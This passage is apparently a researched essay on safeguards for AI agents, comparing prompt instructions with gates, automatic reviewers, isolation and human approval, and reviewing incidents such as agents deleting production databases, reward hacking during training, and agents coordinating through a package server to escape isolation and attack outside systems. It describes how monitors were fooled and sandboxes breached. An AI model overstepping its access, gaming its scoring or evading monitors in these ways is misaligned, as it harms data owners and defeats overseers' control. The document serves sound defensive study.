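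This result is evidence against ranking all instructions as weak remedies. The coders could already edit files in the shared workspace, so the safety lead's authority came entirely from instructions. Assigning a definite job to one agent seems to have made the difference. The Joint Commission similarly requires hospitals to name the job title responsible for each corrective action. "Everyone is responsible for safety" is closer to a slogan, and it had little effect, as Deming would have expected.

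The study's results are hard to generalise because it covered only Claude models and its safety and cost goals conflicted. A program that missed more patients but saved more money did not clearly violate the instructions. The difference between teams and individuals might be smaller with a rule that agents could fully obey.

### How agents differ from staff

An important premise in the case for guardrails was that the effect of advice on people fades. An AI agent, however, receives the same system prompt on its ten-thousandth run as on its first, which changes the earlier arithmetic about reminders. If the prompt lowers the agent's lapse rate as much as the reminder initially lowered the engineers', and the rate stays there, the agent will lapse about once in 10,000 tries, compared with nine times for the engineers.

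The instruction can still stop working if the company changes the model. Company rules in the prompt helped GPT-5.4 far more than GPT-5.4 nano, so a company that switches to a cheaper model may lose most of the benefit even if the prompt stays the same. Reviewers should treat a new model as untested.

Companies can at least test an instruction much more thoroughly on agents than on people. They can run an ordinary experiment in which an agent faces the same two windows 1,000 times, with and without a reminder, and remembers none of its earlier attempts. An engineering manager can't do this with an engineer. In Vaid's study of cheating, a misleading label from an automatic check undid most of the effect of teammates' warnings. Testing could find such a weakness before the agent does any real work.

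One clear advantage people have over AI agents is that they can learn from their own mistakes. An engineer who has deleted a customer database will probably remember it for years and may become the most careful person on the team. An agent that does the same may apologize in detail and list every rule it broke, but its next run starts from the same weights and system prompt. The apology makes no difference to that run unless somebody changes the weights or the prompt, or the harness saves a note that the run will receive.

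Saved notes can become dangerous when they are out of date. Zhang and colleagues include tasks in which an old instruction remains in an agent's memory after circumstances have changed, and others in which an agent relies on information from an earlier session instead of checking the current one. The note "the customer has approved deletions" might be true on Monday, but acting on it on Friday could be disastrous. Someone therefore has to review notes and remove outdated ones, as with obsolete safety forms.

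Accountability also works differently for AI agents. A hospital can suspend a doctor who won't wash their hands, and the prospect of suspension may influence other doctors. Shutting down one agent doesn't change how the other copies behave. The closest equivalent to reward and punishment is training, which changes every copy at once.

### Whether retraining is exhortation

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task in a training environment, a simulated workplace with a way of scoring the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring is faulty, a model can get a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

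OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded the models involved in the Hugging Face incident for breaking into things. One task required an agent to publish a social media post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had administrator powers, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. The scoring rewarded this, though no engineer had told the model to do it. Such probing became more common over part of one training run. When the scoring rewards break-ins, adding a line to the system prompt about staying within bounds would resemble the posters Deming objected to.

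To test how much harm such environments can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that previous models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. Anthropic reports that, in simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own scoring and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training and several of the company's public models behaved less badly in the same security simulations.

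The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is strong evidence that the training caused the change. It does not show how much flawed environments contributed to any real incident, because the researchers deliberately used a high concentration of them, while ordinary training includes many sound ones. It also does not show that removing every flawed environment would make a model careful. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of its incidents.

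Retraining a model falls between exhortation and a guardrail, as those terms are defined for people. It changes the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on anyone remembering a reminder. But the retrained model still has to take the safe action each time, and nothing stops the harm if it doesn't. Retraining is most like giving an entire workforce very effective simulator training, which would rank as intermediate in the action hierarchy. In the running example, retraining might make an agent much less likely to delete the production database, but it would not limit the damage from a single deletion.

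Repairing the training environments is more plausibly a structural change, because it removes a condition that provokes the same fault in one model after another. This is what Reason meant by draining the swamp. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as faulty scoring and impossible tasks, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review before it could return to training. That requirement is a gate on the training process, though it eventually affects the model's habits.

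Like other gates, the automatic monitoring needed careful people to run it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It can also return a model to an earlier version, which a hospital can't do with its staff. In February, after noticing signs of reward hacking in one model, it went back to a version from three days earlier, corrected the environments and resumed training.

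Instructions can have a lasting effect if developers use them during training. In a method it calls inoculation prompting, Anthropic trained a model on examples of cheating on software tests, with prompts that explicitly asked for cheating. The model did not learn to cheat, presumably because it learned to follow the request instead and so would cheat only if asked. The same words in an ordinary system prompt would affect the model only while they stayed there. A sentence can therefore be a passing instruction or part of a structural change, depending on when the model receives it.

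The greatest weakness of retraining is that reviewers can't easily check whether it worked. They can read a login's permissions, but they have to judge a model from samples of its behaviour. The model that Anthropic trained on the flawed environments seemed well behaved in tests that had no obvious grader to satisfy. In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests aimed at the same behaviour, including a faulty security exercise with no permitted solution. Passing shows that a model can stop when that exercise is impossible, but its developers still have to guess how it will behave in impossible situations they haven't tested.

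## Guardrails built around AI agents

Developers can't test a model in every situation it will meet, but they can block certain actions whatever it decides. Every tool call passes through the harness, so developers can program it to check each request and refuse some. The refusal works just as well if the model has lost track of a rule, misread it or reasoned its way around it.

### How a gate stops a forbidden cancellation

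Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested such checks on an agent that handled bookings for a simulated airline. Their gates are functions of the tool the agent wants to use, the arguments it supplies and the current state of the database:

gate(tool, arguments, state) → allow or reject

A gate is ordinary code. It reads the database but never changes it, and it doesn't call a language model, so the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer.

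Suppose the airline lets customers cancel a cheap, uninsured ticket only within 24 hours of buying it. A customer who bought one three days ago tells the agent they bought it this morning and want to cancel.

1. The agent believes the customer and requests the cancellation tool, supplying the booking number.
2. The harness holds the request and runs the gate.
3. The gate looks up the booking and finds the real purchase date, the fare and the lack of insurance.
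4. The gate returns "reject" with a reason, and the cancellation tool never runs.
5. The agent receives the reason in place of the tool's result and can explain the rule to the customer.

Without the gate, the tool would check little more than whether the booking exists. It would then cancel the ticket without an error message, and the agent would report success. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the agent's failures without gates were silent in this way.

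### What the airline experiment found

The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, an old and cheap OpenAI model, with the airline's policy in its instructions. Another model played the customer. An attempt counted as a success if the database ended up in the right state. The agent succeeded in 74 of 250 attempts (29.6%) without gates and 105 (42.0%) with four gates. Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with three times as many attempts and got almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it completed on all five attempts rising from 8% to 26%.

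Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected at least one request, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

The gates varied greatly in quality. To audit them, the researchers compared each rejected request with the correct solution to the task.

| Gate | What it is meant to block | Rejections | Correct rejections |
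|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that does not qualify | 161 | 100% |
| Read first | Changing a record the agent has not looked at | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage | Mispricing or removing bags against the policy | 42 | 5% |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

The cancellation gate accounted for nearly all the benefit, while the baggage gate rejected 40 changes that the correct solution required. Deterministic code can repeat the same mistake every time, but an audit can find the mistake and a programmer can then fix it for every future request.

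Gates added little in two other settings. In a simulated shop, the tools already refused forbidden changes. The agent succeeded in 40 of 64 attempts without gates and 37 with them, a difference that could be due to chance, and a bug in one gate explained most of the drop. On a general test of tool use, the gate rejected nothing in 200 tasks. A company that can edit its tools should therefore put the rule in the tool itself and keep gates for tools that accept any well-formed request.

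The result for a newer model, gpt-5.2, was promising but weaker. Success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran this comparison only once, and the true gain could be from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points. The gates worsened the results on three tasks. Both models are out of date, and a current model may attempt fewer forbidden changes.

The experiment doesn't settle whether gates beat exhortation, because it didn't test a sterner prompt. In one task the customer lied to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without it in at most one of 16. Reddy and colleagues argue that prompting could not have helped, because the agent was wrong about the facts, not the rule. That seems too strong, since an instruction to check the purchase date in the database might have worked. Each rejection also came with a reason,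 which gave the agent advice exactly when it needed it. An ordinary reminder can't do that, and some of the improvement may have come from the advice.

A gate can block a forbidden action without helping the agent to finish. In one task the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale with two small models. Enforcement blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. The agents often finished tasks by breaking the rules, mainly by inventing customer identifiers to get past an identity check. By contrast, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reports that coded rules maintained or improved task completion on three benchmarks. The difference may depend on whether a model is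 capable enough to find a permitted route after a refusal. Sah's result also shows that a gate only stops the requests it rejects, so the agent may still break the policy by a route that the gate doesn't cover.

### When the gate itself crashes

A gate can crash, for instance when a booking has no purchase date. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail open, meaning the harness records the error and lets the request through, so that bugs in the gates don't block legitimate work. That is reasonable for an experiment, or for changes that staff can easily reverse. The alternative is to fail closed, which holds the request until somebody repairs the gate.

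For deleting a production database, failing closed is clearly better, because a wrong deletion may lose the company its customers' data, while a wrong refusal only takes up some of an engineer's time. Crashes are also probably not random, because code tends to crash on inputs its programmer didn't expect, and unusual requests may well be dangerous more often than ordinary ones. Google's disk-erasing software in effect failed open when it treated an empty list as no filter. A gate that fails open can also stop working unnoticed, as GitLab's backups did, unless somebody reads the error log.

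### Rules that code can decide

Programmers can write a gate only for a rule that code can check. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) sorts rules by how precisely they are defined, from strict to fuzzy, and by how firmly the system enforces them, from hard to soft. Hard enforcement means code that gives predictable answers, and soft enforcement means a model that usually complies. Code can enforce a list of forbidden words, but a ban on hateful speech is fuzzy, so a model has to judge. Baracaldo accepts soft enforcement there because nothing firmer exists.

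Baracaldo criticizes strict rules with soft enforcement, such as a system prompt that tells an agent not to delete a database. The paper calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for a real case in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Ordinary access control could have blocked the command.

The nickname is a little unfair to instructions, since some have made agents much more careful in experiments. Baracaldo is happy to leave the rule in the prompt as guidance, where it may keep the agent from proposing something the harness will refuse, but it is a mistake to count the prompt as enforcement.

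Hong and colleagues measured how many rules code could take over, using the written policies of three simulated agents.

| Agent | Rules that code could enforce |
|---|---|
| Customer service | 42 of 51 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 (60%) |

The total is 93 of 126, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as comparing the customer's identity with the name on a ticket, or having the harness request confirmation instead of relying on the model to do so. A language model wrote the medical rules, so that row is weaker evidence about what a hospital would want.

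The 74% applies to agents with a narrow job and a short list of tools. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety benchmarks and found that only seven had rules precise enough to check. No benchmark for general-purpose agents had precise rules that applied across all of an agent's tasks. An agent with a shell can do almost anything in one command, including running a script it has just written, so a gate that checks only the command will miss a lot.

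The rules that code could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, making things up, following a procedure in the right order, and common sense. One rule, for example, barred the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it, and code can't easily tell what counts as asking. Programmers can sometimes substitute a cruder rule that code can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but this would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

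In the running example, code can check whether a database is in production and how many databases the agent has deleted in the past hour, but not whether anyone still needs the data.

Someone also has to translate each rule into code correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites one benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of models' translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. A mistranslated rule is worse than a missing one in one respect, because people will believe it protects them.

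### Limits on what an agent can reach

Other guardrails limit what any request can do rather than inspecting requests. They therefore still work when the agent has a shell, or when an attacker has hijacked it by hiding instructions in a web page or file that it reads (prompt injection).

| Safeguard | Error it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Limited credentials | The agent uses a power its task does not need | Someone has to work out what each task needs, and work stalls if they allow too little |
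| Separate test and production systems | The agent mistakes live data for a test copy | A second system to pay for and keep realistic |
| Delayed deletion | The agent deletes the wrong data and someone notices in time | Extra storage, and a wait before data is really gone |
| Independent backups | The agent destroys or corrupts data in any way | Storage, regular restore tests and the loss of changes since the last copy |
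| Isolation on a sealed-off machine | The agent damages other systems or sends data out | Setting up each new capability, and giving up tasks that need the closed connections |

Agents test these limits in ways that people seldom do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's use of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database. In another example, adapted from the same log, an agent whose login failed began searching configuration files for other logins. An engineer would probably ask a colleague. An agent can search every accessible file in seconds, so a login with limited permissions protects a database only if the agent can't find one with broader permissions. Isolation helps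 by reducing what the agent can search.

Delayed deletion and backups also need credentials separate from the agent's. If the agent's login also lets it empty the store of deleted data, it may do so when trying to free disk space. Neither safeguard helps after a leak, because nobody can recall a file that an agent has published.

Anthropic describes isolation as safe but laborious to maintain, which explains why companies don't isolate everything. Tasks that need the network or the host computer also break the isolation. Still, when *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for agents whose actions are limited, observable or reversible. In practice, 53% restricted their agents' access, and only 20% logged or audited what the agents did.

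### When a second model has to judge

Code can rarely tell whether a user meant to authorise a particular action. Claude Code therefore has an "auto mode", in which a second model reviews requests in place of the user. Fixed rules first let through harmless actions, such as reading a file. A quick filter then gives a yes-or-no verdict on each remaining request, erring towards blocking. If the verdict is no, the reviewer considers the request again at more length. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those can't persuade it to approve.

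According to Anthropic, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests from its staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. The quick filter alone would have missed 6.6%, but it would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary requests, about twenty times as many. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's history.

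The reviewer is a probabilistic safeguard, whereas a login without permission to delete blocks every attempt. If a reviewer misses 17% of dangerous requests and the misses are independent, at least one of ten dangerous requests will get through about 84% of the time. The miss rate also depends on the requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because the reviewer did not check file edits. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends running the agent in an isolated environment.

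A reviewer's value also depends on the model it reviews. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, using 72 prompt-injection scenarios. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attacks succeeded without a reviewer and 5.8% with OpenAI's own reviewer. Against recent Claude models, 0.09% succeeded without a reviewer and none with one. The reviewer had almost no attacks left to stop, presumably because of how Anthropic had trained the models. Anthropic paid for the test and sells one of the products, so the ranking deserves some caution. Still, the fall from 19% to 5.8% is good evidence that reviewers can help a more vulnerable model.

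### How readily people approve requests

The oldest alternative to relying on a model's judgement is asking the user. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone is little evidence that users approve without thinking. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, so they evidently don't agree to everything.

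Anthropic therefore had a research firm study 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests, a decline much like the one hospitals see with drug alerts. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, but even if developers at work caught three times as many of the commands, they would still miss most of them.

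Having a person check the commands that the automatic reviewer allowed would not have helped much in this test. The testers caught six of the 116.

Other studies suggest that knowing the risks doesn't make people check requests. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners studied believed that they read permission requests carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) describes rising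 approval and declining scrutiny across 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people, although approval could also rise because the code improved.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user approval played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request might show a command to run a setup script without showing that the script deletes files. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without careful review. A request that lists the files to be deleted would give people something similar to inspect.

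People could instead decide in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second saw only the ten actions a model had flagged. A third wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

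| Design | Average requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Decide what a model flags | 10 | 53.9% |
| Write rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw, while the group that decided on each action individually allowed only 40%. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already taken care of safety, but Yan did not test that explanation. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered, but people chose "never" only 16 times.

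In the second group, the model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people still approved 46% of them. Perfect detection achieved little when the final decision was left to people inclined to approve. The purchases and messages were imaginary, so people may be more careful with their own money. Yan also added some people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

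Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with its own data if review requests are rare and easy to understand. People who reject 39% of plans can clearly pay attention, and a company can best use that attention by asking for it a few times a week.

### Checking several steps ahead

Gates and reviewers usually examine one request at a time, but a step that looks harmless can lead to harm later. Predictive guardrails ask a model to forecast the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested these guardrails with four models on office-style computer work and simulated household tasks.

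When agents could choose whether to consult the forecast, their safety scores on the computer work rose for two models and fell for two. When the forecast could block an action, all four scores rose, by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but three of the four models completed less of their work. On household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks completed safely for one model and lowered it for the other three. With blocking, the models processed 6.3 times as much text on the computer work and 3.2 times as much on the household tasks.

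The researchers then altered the forecasts for one model. Replacing the real explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points and lowered the completion score by 10.5. Inverting the forecasts gave the highest safety score, 90.1, but a completion score of only 13.7. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from interrupting the agent, regardless of the forecast's content. Because an agent that does nothing looks perfectly safe, anyone evaluating a guardrail should also check how much work gets done.

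*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan against written rules before the agent uses any tool. The agent writes the plan as a kind of flowchart, with a condition on each branch. A program then tries to prove that every path obeys the rules, gives each tool valid inputs and never reaches a dead end. If an agent plans to cancel a booking without checking whether the customer has already flown, the program rejects the plan and points out the missing step. The agent can retry up to eight times.

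The agent can still depart from its plan, so a monitor also checks every request as it arrives. After a refusal, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan, which give it a permitted way forward. This addresses one problem Sah found, that agents recovered from a refusal about a fifth of the time at best.

Agents using the Soteria guardrail broke none of the written rules on 207 tasks with four models. With Claude Opus 4.6, they completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 52% for agents given the policy only in their instructions and 56% for agents using the best rival guardrail. The cost per task rose from about 32 cents to 80 cents. On a set of long computer tasks, success without a violation rose from 11.6% to 18.6%, and the cost fell by more than half.

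The perfect record comes from the monitor. In a comparison using two models, agents with verified plans but no monitor still broke rules 12 times with one model and 22 times with the other. Adding the monitor reduced both counts to zero. This is expected because He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces. They spent a few hours writing and checking the rules for each set of tasks. While auditing the results, they found that they had written some rules incorrectly and left others out. A company would probably discover its own missing rules the same way, by looking at what its agents had already done.

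## What reviews of AI agent incidents changed in 2025 and 2026

Few companies publish a review after one of their agents does real damage, and those that do can choose what to leave out. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often agents cause accidents. They are better evidence of which remedies companies choose after real harm. Some of OpenAI's remedies were soon tested by a second incident.

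### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from plain English. By his account on X, he had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

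The freeze was only an instruction in the chat, and Lemkin concluded that Replit's users had no way to enforce one. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied that such a deletion "should never be possible". Within days Replit began to give applications separate databases for development and production, so that an agent working on the development database could not delete the production one. Masad also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code, so that they could enforce a freeze through a setting instead of relying on the agent to follow a request. Another change made the agent search Replit's documentation. This is closer to training, and might stop an agent from giving wrong advice about backups, but it would not stop a deletion.

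In April 2026, an AI agent was doing a routine job in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, on Anthropic's Claude Opus model. According to Jer Crane, the company's founder, it ran into a login problem, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the production database. The accident was worse because Railway stored the volume's backups with it, so they were deleted too. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

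*The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a second-hand account, describes the credential as an Amazon key, but Crane described it as a Railway token that he had created to manage web domains. He had not known that it could delete anything. When he asked the agent to explain the deletion, it quoted a rule against destructive commands and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one suggests that the agent had the rule and broke it.

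Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, said that the company's website and command-line tool already delayed deletions. The agent had used an older interface that lacked this guardrail. Railway added the delay to that interface and recovered the data from separate disaster backups. Crane also wanted tokens limited to particular tasks, backups stored apart from the data, and confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself. A limited token would have made the command fail, while a delay only gives people longer than nine seconds to notice the command.

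### A false statement in the prompt

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own security exercises for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found six runs, making up three incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems.

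Each exercise asked the model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, provided the environments. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and reached several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

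A model that relied on the false statement about internet access would treat real computers as part of a simulation. In the run with the malicious package, the model wrote early in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack. It then treated the year 2026 on the system clocks as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic now recommends the wording "You should not access the internet", which leaves much less room for argument because going online breaks the rule whether the internet is real or simulated.

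The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden text. Anthropic thought a clear list of permitted systems would probably have kept the models off the internet. In its first review, it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It wrote that, in keeping with a blameless culture, it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

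By the end of August, Anthropic had concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It moved its riskiest internal exercises to stronger isolation. It also built a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, to detect escape attempts. The classifier blocks a suspect action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers now must check before every exercise that the environment is sealed, let the model try to break out under close supervision, and state in the prompt which systems are off limits.

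Some of this depends on care, because Anthropic asked its testers to commit to these practices, and somebody at another company has to remember to follow them. The check before each exercise is more dependable if a program runs it and blocks the exercise when the check fails.

Anthropic had been strengthening its defences since April and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But it acknowledged that the monitoring it had built for its own agents failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

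### Running the incidents again

In July, Anthropic said that the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. Its main evidence was that the models had stated this in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic revised its explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on that reasoning alone.

Researchers obtained the new evidence by restarting a model partway through the recorded incident, changing what it saw, and watching whether it acted differently. Investigators cannot do this with a person. Clearer signs that the internet was real led Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package, to remark more on possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the same model, shown the same results without the history,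 were much more likely to recognise a real system.

Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. A clear statement of scope might have been enough for Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 would probably have needed a barrier as well.

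The reruns also weakened the most hopeful finding of the July review. The newest of the three models had stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. In most of the reruns that model kept attacking, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Simulations provide better evidence of progress. In a copy of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. The later models always correctly described the environment as simulated before taking such an action, so even the 30% is hard to interpret.

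Anthropic now blamed two faults in the models as well as the open connection. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything. It also found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed, and then broke into outside systems. An agent needs a working way to quit before an instruction to quit when in doubt can help.

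One contributing cause was an ordinary product decision that left a gap in the model's training, which in Reason's terms was a latent condition. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks it could not legitimately complete, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. Staff found the other version much more usable, and its slightly worse results in safety tests were within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version, and now calls removing the practice tasks a mistake.

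The assessment also tested whether existing monitors would have detected the incidents. One monitor, which reads records after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. This was a common-cause failure, since the agent and its monitor failed for the same reason. Claude Code's automatic reviewer, which does not see an agent's explanations, would have blocked 66% of the same actions, but only 7% of those in the incident with the newest model, perhaps because that attack looked much like a normal exercise.

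In October Anthropic began to report smaller cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is part of an effort to publish such reports between model releases. It lists four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and using link-shortening services to get round a web tool's limits. Anthropic reports minimal real-world effects. Like near-miss reports in aviation, these reports can show outsiders workarounds before they cause an accident.

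### Warnings at OpenAI, and a repair that lasted a day

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, on 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that needed files it could not download. It tried to reach the internet through a package server, a machine that supplied approved software to isolated agents, and failed. Four days later an agent with a similar problem left a note on that server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found notes there and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May some agents had used it to get online, and around then a team at OpenAI noticed both the board and the forbidden access.

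A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. The responders traced the activity to a security test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. A week later, the agents' traffic took the server down. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it.

On 5 and 6 July OpenAI took the server offline, removed a shared login from new jobs, restricted the requests agents could make and closed the routes they had exploited. Rebuilding the server also happened to erase the message board. The security tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents started a new board by writing messages in folder names, and got back onto the internet through a different weakness. Within days they had broken into Hugging Face.

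This case doesn't fit the action hierarchy well. Removing a login and closing a route are forcing functions, which belong to the top tier, yet the repair lasted one day of testing. A feeding-tube connector that fits only the right socket works partly because nobody is trying to defeat it. An agent stuck on an impossible task may keep looking for other routes, so closing the ones it has already used is not enough. OpenAI had left the package server in place, with a connection that agents could exploit, and had left the unsolved tasks in the test. After the breach, it removed the server from that research environment.

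People had also failed to connect what they knew. The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the importance of the message board, although colleagues had seen it in May. Similarly, a warning from another plant circulated inside the manufacturer for more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs and says it is still reviewing the practices behind them.

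*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the technical report for containing essentially no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. That is a serious gap by the standards of blameless review, because reviewers would want to know what the on-call staff could see on 27 June and why letting the test continue made sense to them. Perhaps suspicious network traffic looked normal in a test of hacking ability. If so, telling staff to take alerts more seriously would do little, and they would need a way to tell whether hacking was permitted.

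The agents' messages show how weak an unwritten limit can be under pressure. One agent reasoned that it should not attack real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was clearly unethical. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not careful enough about whose instructions they accepted.

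### Four parts of a plan

OpenAI divided its response into security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. For security, it now runs high-risk code in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network isolation, so breaking one layer should not open a path to the internet. It also prevents this code from changing its own network limits, and is building tools that use OpenAI's models to keep testing the barriers.

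Other models monitor the agents' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating or escape. OpenAI had such monitors before the incident but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the company had used hindsight to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour.

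The alignment work changes the behaviour that training rewards. More automatic graders will judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and will give credit for identifying a broken task or stopping safely. New training environments will teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

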